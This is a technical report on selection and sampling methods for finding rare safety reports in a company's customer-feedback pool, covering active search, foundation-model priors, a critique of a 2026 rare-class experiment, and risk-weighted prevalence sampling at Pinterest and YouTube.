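Lesci and Vlachos adapted neighbour search to text with AnchorAL. In each round, it uses some labelled examples, called anchors, to retrieve similar texts, then applies any ordinary selection strategy to these texts. It found more minority items than the methods they compared it with, but the results depended strongly on the number and choice of anchors.

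### Active search

Most Positive always labels the message most likely to be positive. This is the best choice for the last label in the budget, but earlier on, labelling a less likely message can be better because it might lead to several other positives. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) works out the best choice at each step when the only aim is to find as many positives as possible, a problem researchers call *active search*.

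Suppose the company has two labels left and three messages to choose from. Two are copies of one complaint, so there is a 30% chance that both are safety reports and a 70% chance that neither is. The third is unrelated and has a 40% chance of being a safety report. Most Positive labels the third message first and then one of the copies, which finds 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 reports on average. The company would do better to label one of the copies first, then the other copy if the first is a report, or the third message if it isn't. This finds 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88 reports on average.

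Garnett and colleagues tested the idea on 38,079 computer science papers linked by citations. The targets were the 2,198 papers from one conference, and each search began with one known target and had 500 labels. Always labelling the paper most likely to be a target found 167 targets on average, looking two steps ahead found 180, and looking three steps ahead found 187. Random selection would have found about 29. Most of the gain came from ranking papers by likelihood, and looking three steps ahead added 12%. Garnett and colleagues also proved that in specially constructed pools, with large clumps of related items, looking further ahead can be better by an arbitrarily large factor.

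Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. Without shortcuts, choosing a single paper to label by looking three steps ahead would have taken about 146 days. Discarding papers that could not be the best choice cut this to 15 seconds. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) trains a neural network to imitate a lookahead search, on the grounds that short-sighted searches tend to get stuck in small groups of targets.

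Like Nguyen and Garnett's diminishing credit for similar finds, *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) rewards variety as well as the number of positives. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) studies a problem closer to the company's, in which the starting examples come from only some families of target and the search also has to reach the missing ones. Its tests cover drug molecules, superconductors and images of defects. Customer messages would be harder in one respect, because nobody has sorted the possible faults into families beforehand.

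### Letting a large model score the pool

A *foundation model*, a large model pretrained on broad data, can score messages from a written description without any labelled examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, use such scores as a starting point in a method called PriorAL:

1. The foundation model gives every item a probability for each class.
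2. A small model, trained on the human labels so far, does the same.
3. The method multiplies the two probabilities for each class and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the foundation model gives a message a 90% chance of being a safety report and the small model gives it 40%, the combined figure is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) = 86%.
4. Items on which the combined prediction is confident keep the foundation model's label and become free training data.
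5. People label the remaining items about which the small model is least certain.

PriorAL would be a poor fit for the company. In step 4, it multiplies each item's uncertainty by the size of its predicted class relative to the largest class. If the foundation model marked 250 messages as safety reports and the rest as ordinary, each suspected report's uncertainty would shrink to 0.5% of its original value, so people would rarely see one. This weighting can help with training, but the company wants people to check the suspected reports.

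The foundation models' own labels varied widely in quality. Their balanced accuracy, the average share of each class labelled correctly, was 92% on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, 53% on film reviews with two classes, and 6% on a long-tailed text collection with 20 classes. Guessing would score 50% on the film reviews and 5% on the text collection. The text collection appears as AG News in the results, but the description of the data suggests that it is really 20 Newsgroups. The text model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards, and a stronger model would probably do better. But the company would have to check its model on some labelled messages before relying on it.

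Zhang and colleagues also tested Most Positive, under the name Most Likely. In 14 of 20 comparisons without label errors, it led to a worse classifier than random selection. On a long-tailed set of questions, with 10% of the pool labelled, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 63%, compared with 87% for random selection. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the chosen labels helped with training, but not how many rare items they included or how well they would serve as a test set. Selecting many rare items can still result in a poor classifier, as it did with Most Positive in the image experiments.

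A simpler approach is to have a language model label the whole pool and let people check the messages it marks. *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a study of Icelandic blog comments, used a model to rate comments on a five-point scale, and people then labelled mainly those rated 1 or 5. The paper acknowledges that this may miss subtle cases. A test set built this way would contain clear safety reports but few borderline ones, so it would make most classifiers look better than they are.

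This kind of labelling is cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on hate speech on TikTok, reports a cost of $29 for 25,000 labels from a GPT model and $44 for 530 human labels, or 0.12 cents and 8.3 cents a label. The cost per safety report found also depends on how often the model is wrong. The table applies these prices to the feedback pool. It assumes that the model recognises 90% of the safety reports, that the human labels are correct, and that people check up to 500 of the marked messages, picked at random if there are more.

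| | Random selection | Model with 0.1% false positives | Model with 3% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the model marks | none | 275 | 1,717 |
| Messages people label | 500 | 275 | 500 |
| Safety reports found | 2.5 | 225 | 66 |
| Hit rate | 0.5% | 82% | 13% |
| Total cost | $42 | $81 | $100 |
| Cost per report found | $16.60 | $0.36 | $1.52 |

Even the weaker model finds reports at less than a tenth of the cost of random selection. Its false positives cost the company far more than running it does, because they use up the human labels before anyone has read about 160 of the reports it marked.

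### Reports unlike the known ones

All of these methods favour messages that resemble something the company already has in mind. In the list of nine messages, the lamp comes last under both Most Positive and Positive-First. Labelling more messages may not help, because the missed cluster effect can keep the search on chargers. This problem is hard to detect from the usual scores. When Silcock and Löwe started with one-sided examples, the F1 score of discriminative active learning was indistinguishable from the best strategy's, but the strategies differed greatly in how much of the missing hate speech their classifiers caught.

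The problem is worse if the model under test supplies the risk score, because the 500 messages with the highest scores include none of the 50 reports that the company's classifier missed. Labelling further down the list, past the threshold, would first find the reports that the classifier narrowly missed. A test most needs to find the reports that the classifier confidently takes for ordinary complaints, and these could be tens of thousands of places down the list.

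A separate model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. A surrogate trained on messages that the classifier flagged will share many of its blind spots. A language model working from a written description has not learned from the company's data and might recognise the lamp, but it will have its own blind spots, and a description written with chargers in mind will bias it towards chargers. It seems sensible to start from several independent sources, such as keywords, a description and complaints made by telephone.

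Rahman and colleagues found that selecting documents to find many positives does not ensure a fair test. They compared selection rules on four document collections already judged for relevance. Labelling the documents most likely to be relevant first was the best way to train a classifier to label the rest. On the two collections where relevant documents were rarest, people had to label 30% to 40% of the documents for the combined human and classifier labels to reach an F1 of 90%, against 70% to 80% with random selection. But when they used only the human labels to rank competing search engines, random selection came closest to the official ranking in three of the four collections. The exception was the collection with the fewest relevant documents, where 5.4% were relevant, still about ten times the share of safety reports in the feedback pool. One possible explanation is that choosing documents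 that resemble known ones gives an advantage to search engines that retrieve the same kind. A company comparing two classifiers on reports it found this way could make the same error and choose the one that is best at finding reports of melted chargers.

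## A 2026 comparison of selection strategies on text datasets

In March 2026, Purificato and colleagues published an experiment on how many minority items several of these strategies collect for a text test set. Their own strategy, Agreement, performed best. It may well be the best of the three they show, but the published scores don't fit the definition they give, so the size of its advantage is unknown.

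### The design

The experiment is a small part of a study on estimating a model's performance from few labels. The study covers 18 datasets: 12 for text classification, two for marking names, two for marking parts of speech and two for summarisation. Purificato and colleagues embedded each test set and recorded the tested model's answers. They then used eight strategies to choose items to label, and compared the model's score on those items with its score on the whole test set. They tested three language models with four embedding models, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. In this main comparison the strategies performed about equally well, with the Agreement strategy slightly ahead at small budgets.

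The rare-class experiment counted how many items of the smallest class each strategy selected and converted the count into an F1 score. The paper gives the F1 scores but not the counts, and only for three of the eight strategies (Agreement, random selection and the SVM surrogate) on two of the datasets, Emotion and PubMed. None of these three strategies uses the tested model's answers, so trying three tested models adds no evidence here. The choice of embedding model could matter, but the paper shows results for only one, Qwen.

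Emotion has 2,000 test texts in six classes, and the smallest class has 66 texts (3.30%). PubMed's classes are the roles that sentences play in the abstracts of medical trials. Dernoncourt and Lee (2017) list them in *PubMed 200k RCT* as background, objective, method, result and conclusion. *Sectioning of Biomedical Abstracts* (2022) reports a test set of about 2,500 abstracts and 30,000 sentences, which matches the pool size that Purificato and colleagues give. The smallest class has 2,367 sentences (7.89% of the pool), or nearly one per abstract, so it is probably the sentences that state a trial's objective. Because a typical abstract contains a sentence of this kind, the class is a poor stand-in for a rare event.

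### The published scores

The table shows the published F1 scores. The last two columns were calculated for this report from the stated definition of F1, the pool sizes and the class shares. The formulas are 2k/(B + M) for the score and BM/N for the average number of items that random selection finds.

| Dataset | Labels | Agreement | Random | Surrogate (SVM) | Random selection should score | Highest possible score |
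|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 75 | 0.031 ± 0.006 | 0.022 ± 0.012 | 0.022 ± 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.936 |
| Emotion | 150 | 0.042 ± 0.008 | 0.036 ± 0.009 | 0.029 ± 0.006 | 0.046 | 0.611 |
| Emotion | 450 | 0.044 ± 0.006 | 0.033 ± 0.007 | 0.035 ± 0.008 | 0.058 | 0.256 |
| Emotion | 750 | 0.047 ± 0.003 | 0.043 ± 0.003 | 0.044 ± 0.006 | 0.061 | 0.162 |
| PubMed | 100 | 0.096 ± 0.001 | 0.041 ± 0.008 | 0.072 ± 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.081 |
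| PubMed | 500 | 0.151 ± 0.003 | 0.074 ± 0.007 | 0.103 ± 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.349 |
| PubMed | 1,500 | 0.145 ± 0.006 | 0.094 ± 0.007 | 0.133 ± 0.007 | 0.061 | 0.776 |
| PubMed | 3,000 | 0.125 ± 0.005 | 0.102 ± 0.006 | 0.113 ± 0.005 | 0.088 | 0.882 |

Purificato and colleagues conclude that Agreement scores highest on both datasets, followed by the surrogate and then random selection. They say the advantage is largest at small budgets, citing PubMed at 100 labels, where Agreement scores more than twice as high as random selection.

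The ranking holds at every budget on PubMed but not on Emotion, where the surrogate ties with random selection at 75 labels, trails it at 150, and leads by only 0.001 or 0.002 at the two larger budgets. Agreement comes first at all four budgets on Emotion, but its lead over random selection is small compared with the ± figures. Purificato and colleagues do not say whether those figures are standard deviations, which describe how much single runs vary, or standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average. With ten runs, Agreement's lead on Emotion is fairly convincing at 450 and 750 labels if they are standard deviations, but chance could explain it at every budget if they are standard errors. Agreement's lead over random selection on PubMed is convincing either way.

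### Scores that don't fit the definition

On PubMed, a strategy that spent all 100 labels on minority sentences would have an F1 of 200/2,467, or 0.081. Agreement's published score of 0.096 is therefore impossible under the stated definition. The published score of 0.041 for random selection is also wrong, because 100 random sentences contain about eight minority sentences, which gives an F1 of 0.006.

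Working backwards from each score to the number of minority sentences it would require makes the problem easier to see:

| Labels on PubMed | Random selection should find | Count that random selection's score requires | Count that Agreement's score requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 51 | 118 |
| 500 | 39 | 106 | 216 |
| 1,500 | 118 | 182 | 280 |
| 3,000 | 237 | 274 | 335 |

The counts at larger budgets are possible but still odd. Between 500 and 3,000 labels, Agreement's minority-class count would rise by 119, which is only 4.8% of the 2,500 extra labels. Random selection would have done better, at 7.9%.

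The published scores on the Emotion dataset are too low. At every budget, random selection should score higher than every published figure, including Agreement's. At 750 labels it should find about 25 of the 66 minority texts, but its published score corresponds to about 18. The average of ten random runs would normally fall within two or three texts of 25, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

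A smaller pool would not explain the PubMed figures, because at a prevalence of 7.89%, random selection's score at 100 labels would fit a pool of about 3,600 sentences, while its score at 3,000 labels would fit one of about 20,800. The published figures are not hit rates either, because random selection's hit rate on PubMed would stay near 7.9% at every budget, while its published scores rise from 4.1% to 10.2%. A constant scaling error would not explain the scores, since they are too high on one dataset and too low on the other. Purificato and colleagues refer readers to a repository for the rest of their results but give no address, and the cause remains unknown without the code or the counts.

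### What can be kept

The order of the methods may be right. With the same budget and pool, F1 ranks selections exactly as the minority count does, so a mistake that affected all three strategies in the same way would probably not change their order. If the mistake was of that kind, Agreement found more minority items than random selection on PubMed and probably on Emotion, and the surrogate beat random selection only on PubMed. If the mistake affected the strategies differently, the order could be wrong too.

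There is no good reason to trust the size of the gain on PubMed at 100 labels, because one of the two scores is impossible and the other is more than six times too high. At a fixed budget, the ratio of two F1 scores equals the ratio of the numbers of minority sentences found, so these scores would mean that Agreement found 2.3 times as many as random selection. If that ratio were right and random selection found its expected eight sentences, Agreement would have found about 18 and scored 0.015.

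Even if the true ratio were 2.3, the company would find an average of only about six safety reports among 500 labelled messages from its feedback pool, up from 2.5. Labelling 500 of the messages that the classifier flags finds about 100, but none of the reports that the classifier missed.

The choice of datasets also limits the result. Purificato and colleagues say they chose Emotion and PubMed because these have the highest class imbalance, but their own list of class shares contradicts this. FNC-1, which pairs news headlines with articles, has a class of 1.5%, and TREC-6, a set of questions, has one of 1.8%. The name-marking and parts-of-speech sets have classes of 1% or less. TREC-6 would be a poor test because its pool of 500 contains only nine items of its rare class. FNC-1 would have been a better choice because it has about 75 among 4,998, slightly more than Emotion's 66.

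FNC-1 and TREC-6 come from the benchmark introduced in *ActiveGLAE* (Rauch, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2023), but Emotion and PubMed do not. The smallest classes in Emotion and PubMed make up 3.3% and 7.9% of examples, about seven and 16 times the 0.5% share of safety reports in the feedback pool, so the experiment provides little evidence of how any strategy performs on classes that rare.

### Later and related experiments

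No one appears to have published a replication of the rare-class experiment. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues continue the work on active testing in *Prediction--Powered Active Testing*, but their benchmarks are regression tasks, where a model predicts a number, so the tasks have no classes.

The nearest later benchmark, by Silcock and Löwe (October 2026), used classes of 1% and 1.34%. They note that earlier comparisons of selection strategies with modern language models used classes of at least 5–10%, a range that includes PubMed's 7.9%. They did not test Agreement, and their aim was to train a classifier, but their results show how much the ranking of strategies depends on the task. On news articles, with the one-sided starting examples, the classifier trained on least confidence's choices reached an F1 of 0.73, against 0.41 for random selection. On hate speech, least confidence reached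 0.06 and random selection 0.13.

The ranking can also reverse between text and images. In Zaher and colleagues' image searches, discriminative active learning lost the lead it had on hate speech. Farthest-point selection did slightly worse than random selection, reaching 8.7% of the class's clusters after 250 labels, compared with 11.1% for random.

Two other studies report the rare items selected in a form that readers can check. In *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025), the rarer class was the normal X-rays, at 13.3%. Random selection picked them in about that proportion, as expected, while entropy sampling picked 35.3%, about 2.7 times their natural share. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) plots the share of selected items that came from a rarer group of images, and uses random selection to show the group's natural share. If Purificato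 and colleagues had printed hit rates beside the class shares, readers would have immediately noticed a random hit rate far from 7.9% on PubMed.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The first step is to repeat the PubMed comparison at 100 labels and publish the counts, which needs little computing because Agreement runs in seconds. If Agreement averages about 18 minority sentences and random selection about eight, the published ratio was right and only the scores were wrong. The random runs also test the code before any strategies are compared, because their average must come close to BM/N if the code is correct.

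The repeat should also include a selection of the shortest sentences, to check whether Agreement does any better than ranking by length.

A fuller experiment would use much rarer classes and therefore much larger pools. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a pool of 50,000 contains only five members of the class, too few to compare strategies. The table is for pools of one million items and 500 labels. Its last column gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, a strategy that finds 50% more members of the class than random selection. This calculation assumes that the number found varies from run to run about as much as it does with random selection.

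| Prevalence | Members in the pool | Random selection finds, on average | Random draws that find none | Runs per strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 16 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 160 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.05 | 95% | 1,600 |

Ten runs are too few to detect a gain of this size, even at 1%. Detecting a strategy that finds 20 times as many items as random selection would take far fewer runs, and the company would care more about a gain of that size.

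Few collections have a million labelled texts, but the full PubMed collection has 2.3 million labelled sentences. Researchers could remove most sentences of one class to reach the prevalence they want. Combes and colleagues did something similar with images, building datasets with a chosen degree of imbalance.

The weakness of this approach is that a thinned-out class may still be easy to recognise. Silcock and Löwe thinned out their news topics, and nearly every strategy beat random selection on them. Most did no better than random on the hate speech, which was already rare. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. ActiveGLAE uses naturally imbalanced datasets because they are more realistic. A good experiment would include both kinds, using thinned-out classes to isolate the effect of prevalence and naturally rare ones to check whether the result carries over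 to real problems.

Every strategy should face the same conditions in each run, so Silcock and Löwe gave them all the same data and starting examples. They repeated each comparison 25 times and tested the differences within runs, so that a lucky set of starting examples helped every strategy equally. They also applied a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons, because some differences will look significant by chance.

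The experiment should also fix in advance how each strategy gets its first examples and count those labels against the budget. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 100 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no member of the class.

Several embedding models are also necessary. In *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025) tested seven embedding models on ten datasets and found that the best strategy depended on both the embedding model and the task. Purificato and colleagues modelled their set-up on this work. The 2025 study judged strategies by the accuracy of the classifier they trained, but a strategy that uses embeddings to find rare items could be just as sensitive to the embedding model and the task.

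The existing labels need checking too. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a large surrogate failed on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that Purificato and colleagues also use. The failure came from items on which the tested model had done very badly. Of the 45 worst, 75% were mislabelled, and removing the worst items solved the problem. A smaller surrogate had worked well without this cleaning.

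Such errors do more damage when the class is rare, because a strategy could look excellent by collecting items wrongly labelled as members. People would have to reread every item labelled as a member, about 1,100 items in a pool of one million with 100 true members and an error rate of 0.1%. They would also have to reread a sample of the rest, because a strategy gets no credit for finding a true member that is wrongly labelled as a non-member.

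## Sampling in proportion to a risk score

The company can draw messages at random while giving those with higher risk scores a higher chance of selection. This produces an *enriched sample*, a labelled subset that holds more minority items, here safety reports, than a simple random sample would. Unlike labelling only the highest-scoring messages, this method gives every message a known chance of selection above zero, called its *selection probability*. The company can use these probabilities to correct its estimates for the enrichment.

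Pinterest draws such a sample every day to measure prevalence by views. When Dobi and colleagues described the system in February 2026, it had been running for over a year. A language model labels the items, and its errors affect the estimate however good the sampling is.

### Weighting and drawing the items

Each item j that anyone viewed that day gets a weight:

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Cⱼ is the item's number of views and sⱼ is its risk score, which comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The chance of picking the item on any one draw is its share of the total weight, pⱼ = wⱼ / Σw. The other three symbols are settings:

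- ν (nu) controls the influence of views. At 0 they have none, and at 1 an item with ten times the views is ten times as likely to come up. Values in between soften the pull of very popular items.
- γ (gamma) controls the influence of the risk score. At 0 it has none. At 1, an item that scores 0.8 is four times as likely to come up as one that scores 0.2. At 2 it is 16 times as likely, and at 4 it is 256 times as likely.
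- ε (epsilon) is a small floor that gives even an item with a score of zero some chance.

With ν = 1 and γ = 0, Pinterest would sample by views alone, and with both at 0 it would sample items uniformly. An item without a score is given a substitute, such as the day's median score, so that new uploads can still be sampled.

Pinterest has tens of millions of items to choose from each day, so it uses *weighted reservoir sampling*, which needs only one pass through the data:

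1. Give each item a random number U between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate its key, −log(U) / w.
3. Keep the B items with the smallest keys, and discard the rest along the way.

A high weight shrinks the key, so a high-weight item can be sampled with a moderate U, while a low-weight item needs a U very close to 1. Suppose the company's 1,000 flagged messages all have a risk score of 0.5 and the other 49,000 all score 0.01. Feedback messages have no views, so at γ = 1 the weights equal the scores. With 500 labels, the largest sampled key is about 0.54, so a flagged message needs a U above 0.76 and an unflagged one needs a U above 0.995.

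Because no item can come up twice, the chances of selection are not exactly proportional to the weights. Efraimidis (2010), in *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams*, gives the example of drawing two items from four with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2. Exact proportionality would give the heaviest item an 80% chance, but this method gives it 70%. The gap is negligible when the sample is a tiny part of the pool. In the company's pool, a flagged message has a 23.6% chance of selection instead of 25.3%. Pinterest stores the cut-off key, τ, to calculate each item's chance as approximately 1 − exp(−wτ).

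### Reweighting the sample

The share of positives in an enriched sample is far higher than in the pool, so Pinterest divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

Both sums run over the labelled items, and Yᵢ is again 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Under this *inverse-probability weighting*, an item with a fiftieth of another's chance of being drawn counts fifty times as much, because it stands for fifty times as many items that were not drawn. If ν = 1, the views in Cᵢ and pᵢ cancel, so labels differ in weight only because of their risk scores.

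At γ = 1, the company would label about 253 flagged messages and 247 others. It would find about 51 safety reports, twenty times as many as in a random sample. Each flagged label would stand for about four messages and each unflagged label for about 198.

One sample can be reused for many estimates. Pinterest stores a breakdown of each sampled item's views by country, part of the site and age of the content, so it can apply the formula to the views from one country without drawing a new sample. The interval is wider when few sampled items had views there.

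### How strongly to favour high scores

Favouring high scores finds more rare items, but beyond a certain point it makes the estimate less accurate. The table shows this for the company's 500 labels, where the true M is 250. The figures are averages over many samples and leave out the floor, which has little effect here. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth.

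| γ | Chance of a flagged message relative to an unflagged one | Safety reports found | Messages that one unflagged label stands for | Effective sample size | Standard error of the estimate of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 100 | 500 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 13 | 112 | 454 | 93 |
| 1 | 50 | 51 | 198 | 258 | 103 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 98 | 5,098 | 10 | 505 |

At γ = 2, only about one sample in 100 contains a safety report that the classifier missed. The company would estimate M at around 5,300 from that sample and around 200 from each of the other 99. The estimates average to the correct value, 250, so the method is unbiased, but any single estimate is either too low or far too high.

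*Effective sample size* measures how unequal the weights are. If aᵢ = Cᵢ/pᵢ is the weight of a labelled item in the estimate, then

effective sample size = (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ²

Ten labels with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If nine have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 91, the effective sample size is 100² / (9 + 91²) = 1.2. The estimate then depends almost entirely on whether the tenth item is positive.

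Dobi and colleagues simulated the trade-off with 300,000 invented items, of which 0.5% broke a policy. Most items had between one and ten views, and a few had very many. The average risk score was 0.8 for violating items and 0.2 for the others. They drew 500 samples of 10,000 labels at each setting, with ν = 1.

- Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of positives from 0.5% to 1.9%, or from about 50 items to 190. The 95% interval became 46% narrower, which would otherwise take more than three times as many labels.
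- Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 0.08 of the labels, or 800.
- At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, although 20% of the draws were positive. The effective sample size was about 0.01 of the labels, or 100.

The 2,000 positive draws at γ = 4 outnumber the roughly 1,500 violating items in the whole population. The simulation sampled with replacement, so many of those draws were repeats.

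However, effective sample size is a poor guide to the width of the interval. At γ = 2, a planning formula that Dobi and colleagues give for cases where the weights vary little would predict an interval 3.5 times as wide as at γ = 0, but the simulated interval was less than half as wide. Effective sample size in this form assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, as *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased samples, explains. Here they are related by design, since the heaviest weights belong to low-scoring items, nearly all of which are harmless. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) doubt that the effective sample size formula is even a reasonable approximation. It is still useful as a warning that a few labels could dominate the result.

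YouTube's version of the method starts from the best possible weights. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, shows that the variance of the estimate depends on the sum, over all videos, of

violation rate × (share of views)² / chance of selection

where the violation rate is that of videos with the same risk score. The sum is smallest when the chance of selection is proportional to the share of views times the square root of the violation rate. Among the company's messages, 20% of the flagged ones are safety reports and about 0.1% of the others are, a ratio of 196. A flagged message should therefore be 14 times as likely to come up as an unflagged one. The standard error would be 89, the lowest that any such weighting can reach, but the company would find only about 23 reports. The best design for estimating M therefore finds less than a quarter as many reports as γ =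 2 does. Estimating the classifier's F1 calls for different weights again.

To use this rule, YouTube must estimate the violation rate at each score from past labels. If no past label in a low-scoring group was positive, the estimated rate is zero and the draw will never include that group again. One remedy is to mix the weighted draw with a plain one, so that a fixed share λ of the sample ignores the risk score. No label can then count more than 1/λ times as much as it would in a plain sample. Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

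If the company used a mixture, drawing a fifth of its sample uniformly and the rest at γ = 2, it would find about 79 safety reports, and the standard error would fall from 505 to about 154. That error is slightly lower than with random selection, and the sample would contain over thirty times as many reports. Pinterest's floor gives much weaker protection. With the floor at one in a million, as in the simulation, a violating item with a score of zero would almost never be sampled, but it would dominate the estimate if it were.

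### Results on real data

Over a year of daily runs at Pinterest, sampling by views and risk score found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many positives in three policy areas as sampling by views alone did with the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps the prevalence of these violations confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether an elevenfold gain means going from ten positives to 114 or from 1,000 to 11,400. Dobi and colleagues also don't report how much narrower the production intervals became. The gain in precision is probably smaller than the gain in positives suggests, because the positives don't all count equally in the estimate.

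The paper reports that the smallest week-to-week changes the system can reliably detect range from 5.0% to 6.5% of the average level. The three areas use between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day. By the paper's conversion formula, each daily estimate is about as precise as one based on 500 to 900 equally weighted positives.

In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) divide Pinterest's risk score into ten equal ranges. Sampling by views alone put roughly 80% of the sample in the lowest range and only about 2% in each of the higher ones. When they sampled by views multiplied by the score, every range received at least about 7%. The researchers use these labels to estimate the violation rate in each range, then apply the rates to the views in later experiments without labelling anything new.

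At YouTube, the weighted sample contained more than three times as many positives and the interval was over 30% narrower. Tripling the number of positives would narrow the interval by 42% if they all had equal weight, so the uneven weights reduced the gain.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Amazon researchers Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) sampled by a risk score to estimate how often a classifier is wrong. They tested this on six datasets, including a private set of 342,035 cases with an error rate of 0.44%, close to the share of safety reports in the feedback pool. With 500 labels on that set, weighted sampling was 4.2 times as efficient as random sampling, meaning that its mean squared error was 4.2 times lower. On a breast cancer dataset with only 285 cases, its efficiency was 0.92, slightly worse than random sampling. Dividing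 the data into groups and sampling by score within each one raised the two figures to 6.3 and 1.65. Grouping didn't help with 2,500 labels on the private set, where efficiency was 4.5 with groups and 4.9 without, a difference well within the error of the experiment.

The exponents on the score in their published results lie between 0.25 and 1, which fits Liu's square root (an exponent of 0.5). But they tried a range of exponents on data whose labels they already had. A company with no labels has to guess the exponent, so its gains would probably be smaller.

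### When the risk score gets worse

A risk score becomes less accurate as content changes. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by making the scores less informative while keeping the items and their labels the same, with γ = 1.

| Loss of accuracy | Average score of violating and harmless items | Share of positives in the sample | Width of the interval | Effective sample size, as a share of labels |
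|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 and 0.20 | 1.9% | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Moderate | 0.57 and 0.23 | 1.2% | 1.27 | 0.43 |
| Severe | 0.50 and 0.29 | 0.8% | 1.63 | 0.49 |

The interval became 27% and then 63% wider, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. They stayed accurate because the reweighting uses the probabilities from the actual draw, which are known exactly however good or bad the score is. Even the worst score gave an interval about 12% narrower than using no score. The effective sample size rose slightly as the estimates got worse, so a team that watched only this number would have missed the problem, which was clear from the fall in positives.

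The simulation spread the violating items' scores broadly, so very few had scores near zero. It didn't test the harder case in which a whole kind of violation, like the lamp that gave a child a shock, gets scores near zero. In the company's pool, all 50 reports that the classifier missed have a score of 0.01. At γ = 1, 78% of samples contain none of them. In those samples the estimate of M is about 200, which is too low, and the company would be too confident in it because the usual formula gives a standard error of about 27, when the true one is 103.

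Liu describes the same problem at YouTube. In a small example with 1,000 labels, the estimated standard error was on average 40% too small whenever the sample contained no positives from the low-risk group. Weighted sampling makes such samples more common because it takes fewer items from low-risk groups. The ordinary interval performed poorly until there were about 100,000 labels. YouTube instead uses a stratified Wilson interval, which adds a few imaginary labels to each score group so that a group with no positives in the sample isn't treated as certainly harmless. This interval tends to be slightly too wide, which is safer than being too narrow.

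Missing labels can cause a bias that the weights don't correct. If reviewers work through the highest scores first and the company calculates its estimate before they finish, low-scoring items will be under-represented. Liu corrects this by calculating the violation rate within each score group from the labelled items, then combining the groups according to their known shares of views. This works if, within each group, violating items are no more likely than harmless ones to be missing a label.

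### Setting up the system

Pinterest sets up the measurement of a new policy in four steps:

1. Choose the target precision. With equally weighted positives, the 95% interval extends about 1.96/√k of the estimate on either side, where k is the number of positives. About 100 positives therefore give an estimate within 20%.
2. Label a pilot sample to get a rough idea of the prevalence and of how well the risk score separates violating items from harmless ones.
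3. Choose the settings. Use the smallest γ that yields enough positives, and keep the effective sample size well clear of collapse. If the class is still too rare, increase the number of labels or combine several days.
4. Monitor the number of positives, the effective sample size and the width of the interval every day.

When Pinterest updates the model that supplies the risk scores, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree. Adding labels does not always stabilise an estimate. Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, inconsistent labelling and changes in the mix of topics caused more of the day-to-day variation than sampling did.

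If the company wanted to know M to within 20%, it would have to stop at the first step, because even with the best weights, 500 labels leave an uncertainty of about 70% either way. Reaching 20% would take about 4,500 labels, covering all 1,000 flagged messages and a random 3,500 of the rest. That is about a third of the 14,000 that random sampling needs, but nine times the budget. If the company mainly wants examples to study and a rough estimate is enough, a mixed draw of 500 is a sensible choice.

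### Widening a gold set with propensity scores

Pinterest uses a different kind of score to choose items for its *gold set*, the reference set that specialists label. The gold set should include as many kinds of content as possible, and specialists' time is expensive. Tian and colleagues therefore look for items unlike those already in it:

1. Turn every item into an embedding.
2. Train a model to predict, from the embedding, whether an item is already in the gold set. The prediction is the item's *propensity score*.
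3. Send candidates with low propensity scores to the specialists, add the newly labelled items to the gold set, and repeat.

The candidates come from sources such as user reports and the daily prevalence samples. If the company had a gold set of mostly charger complaints, another charger complaint might get a propensity score of 0.9 and the lamp complaint 0.05, so the lamp complaint would go to the specialists first. This method resembles discriminative active learning and has the same weakness, because a string of random letters would also get a low score.

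Tian and colleagues track the result with two measures. Semantic coverage is the share of 256 content clusters that contain at least one gold item. Distributional divergence compares the gold set's mix of clusters with the mix on the live site, and runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no clusters in common. A high divergence is acceptable because the gold set favours rare items on purpose. The clusters come from image embeddings, so a new kind of harmful caption on an ordinary-looking picture may not raise coverage.

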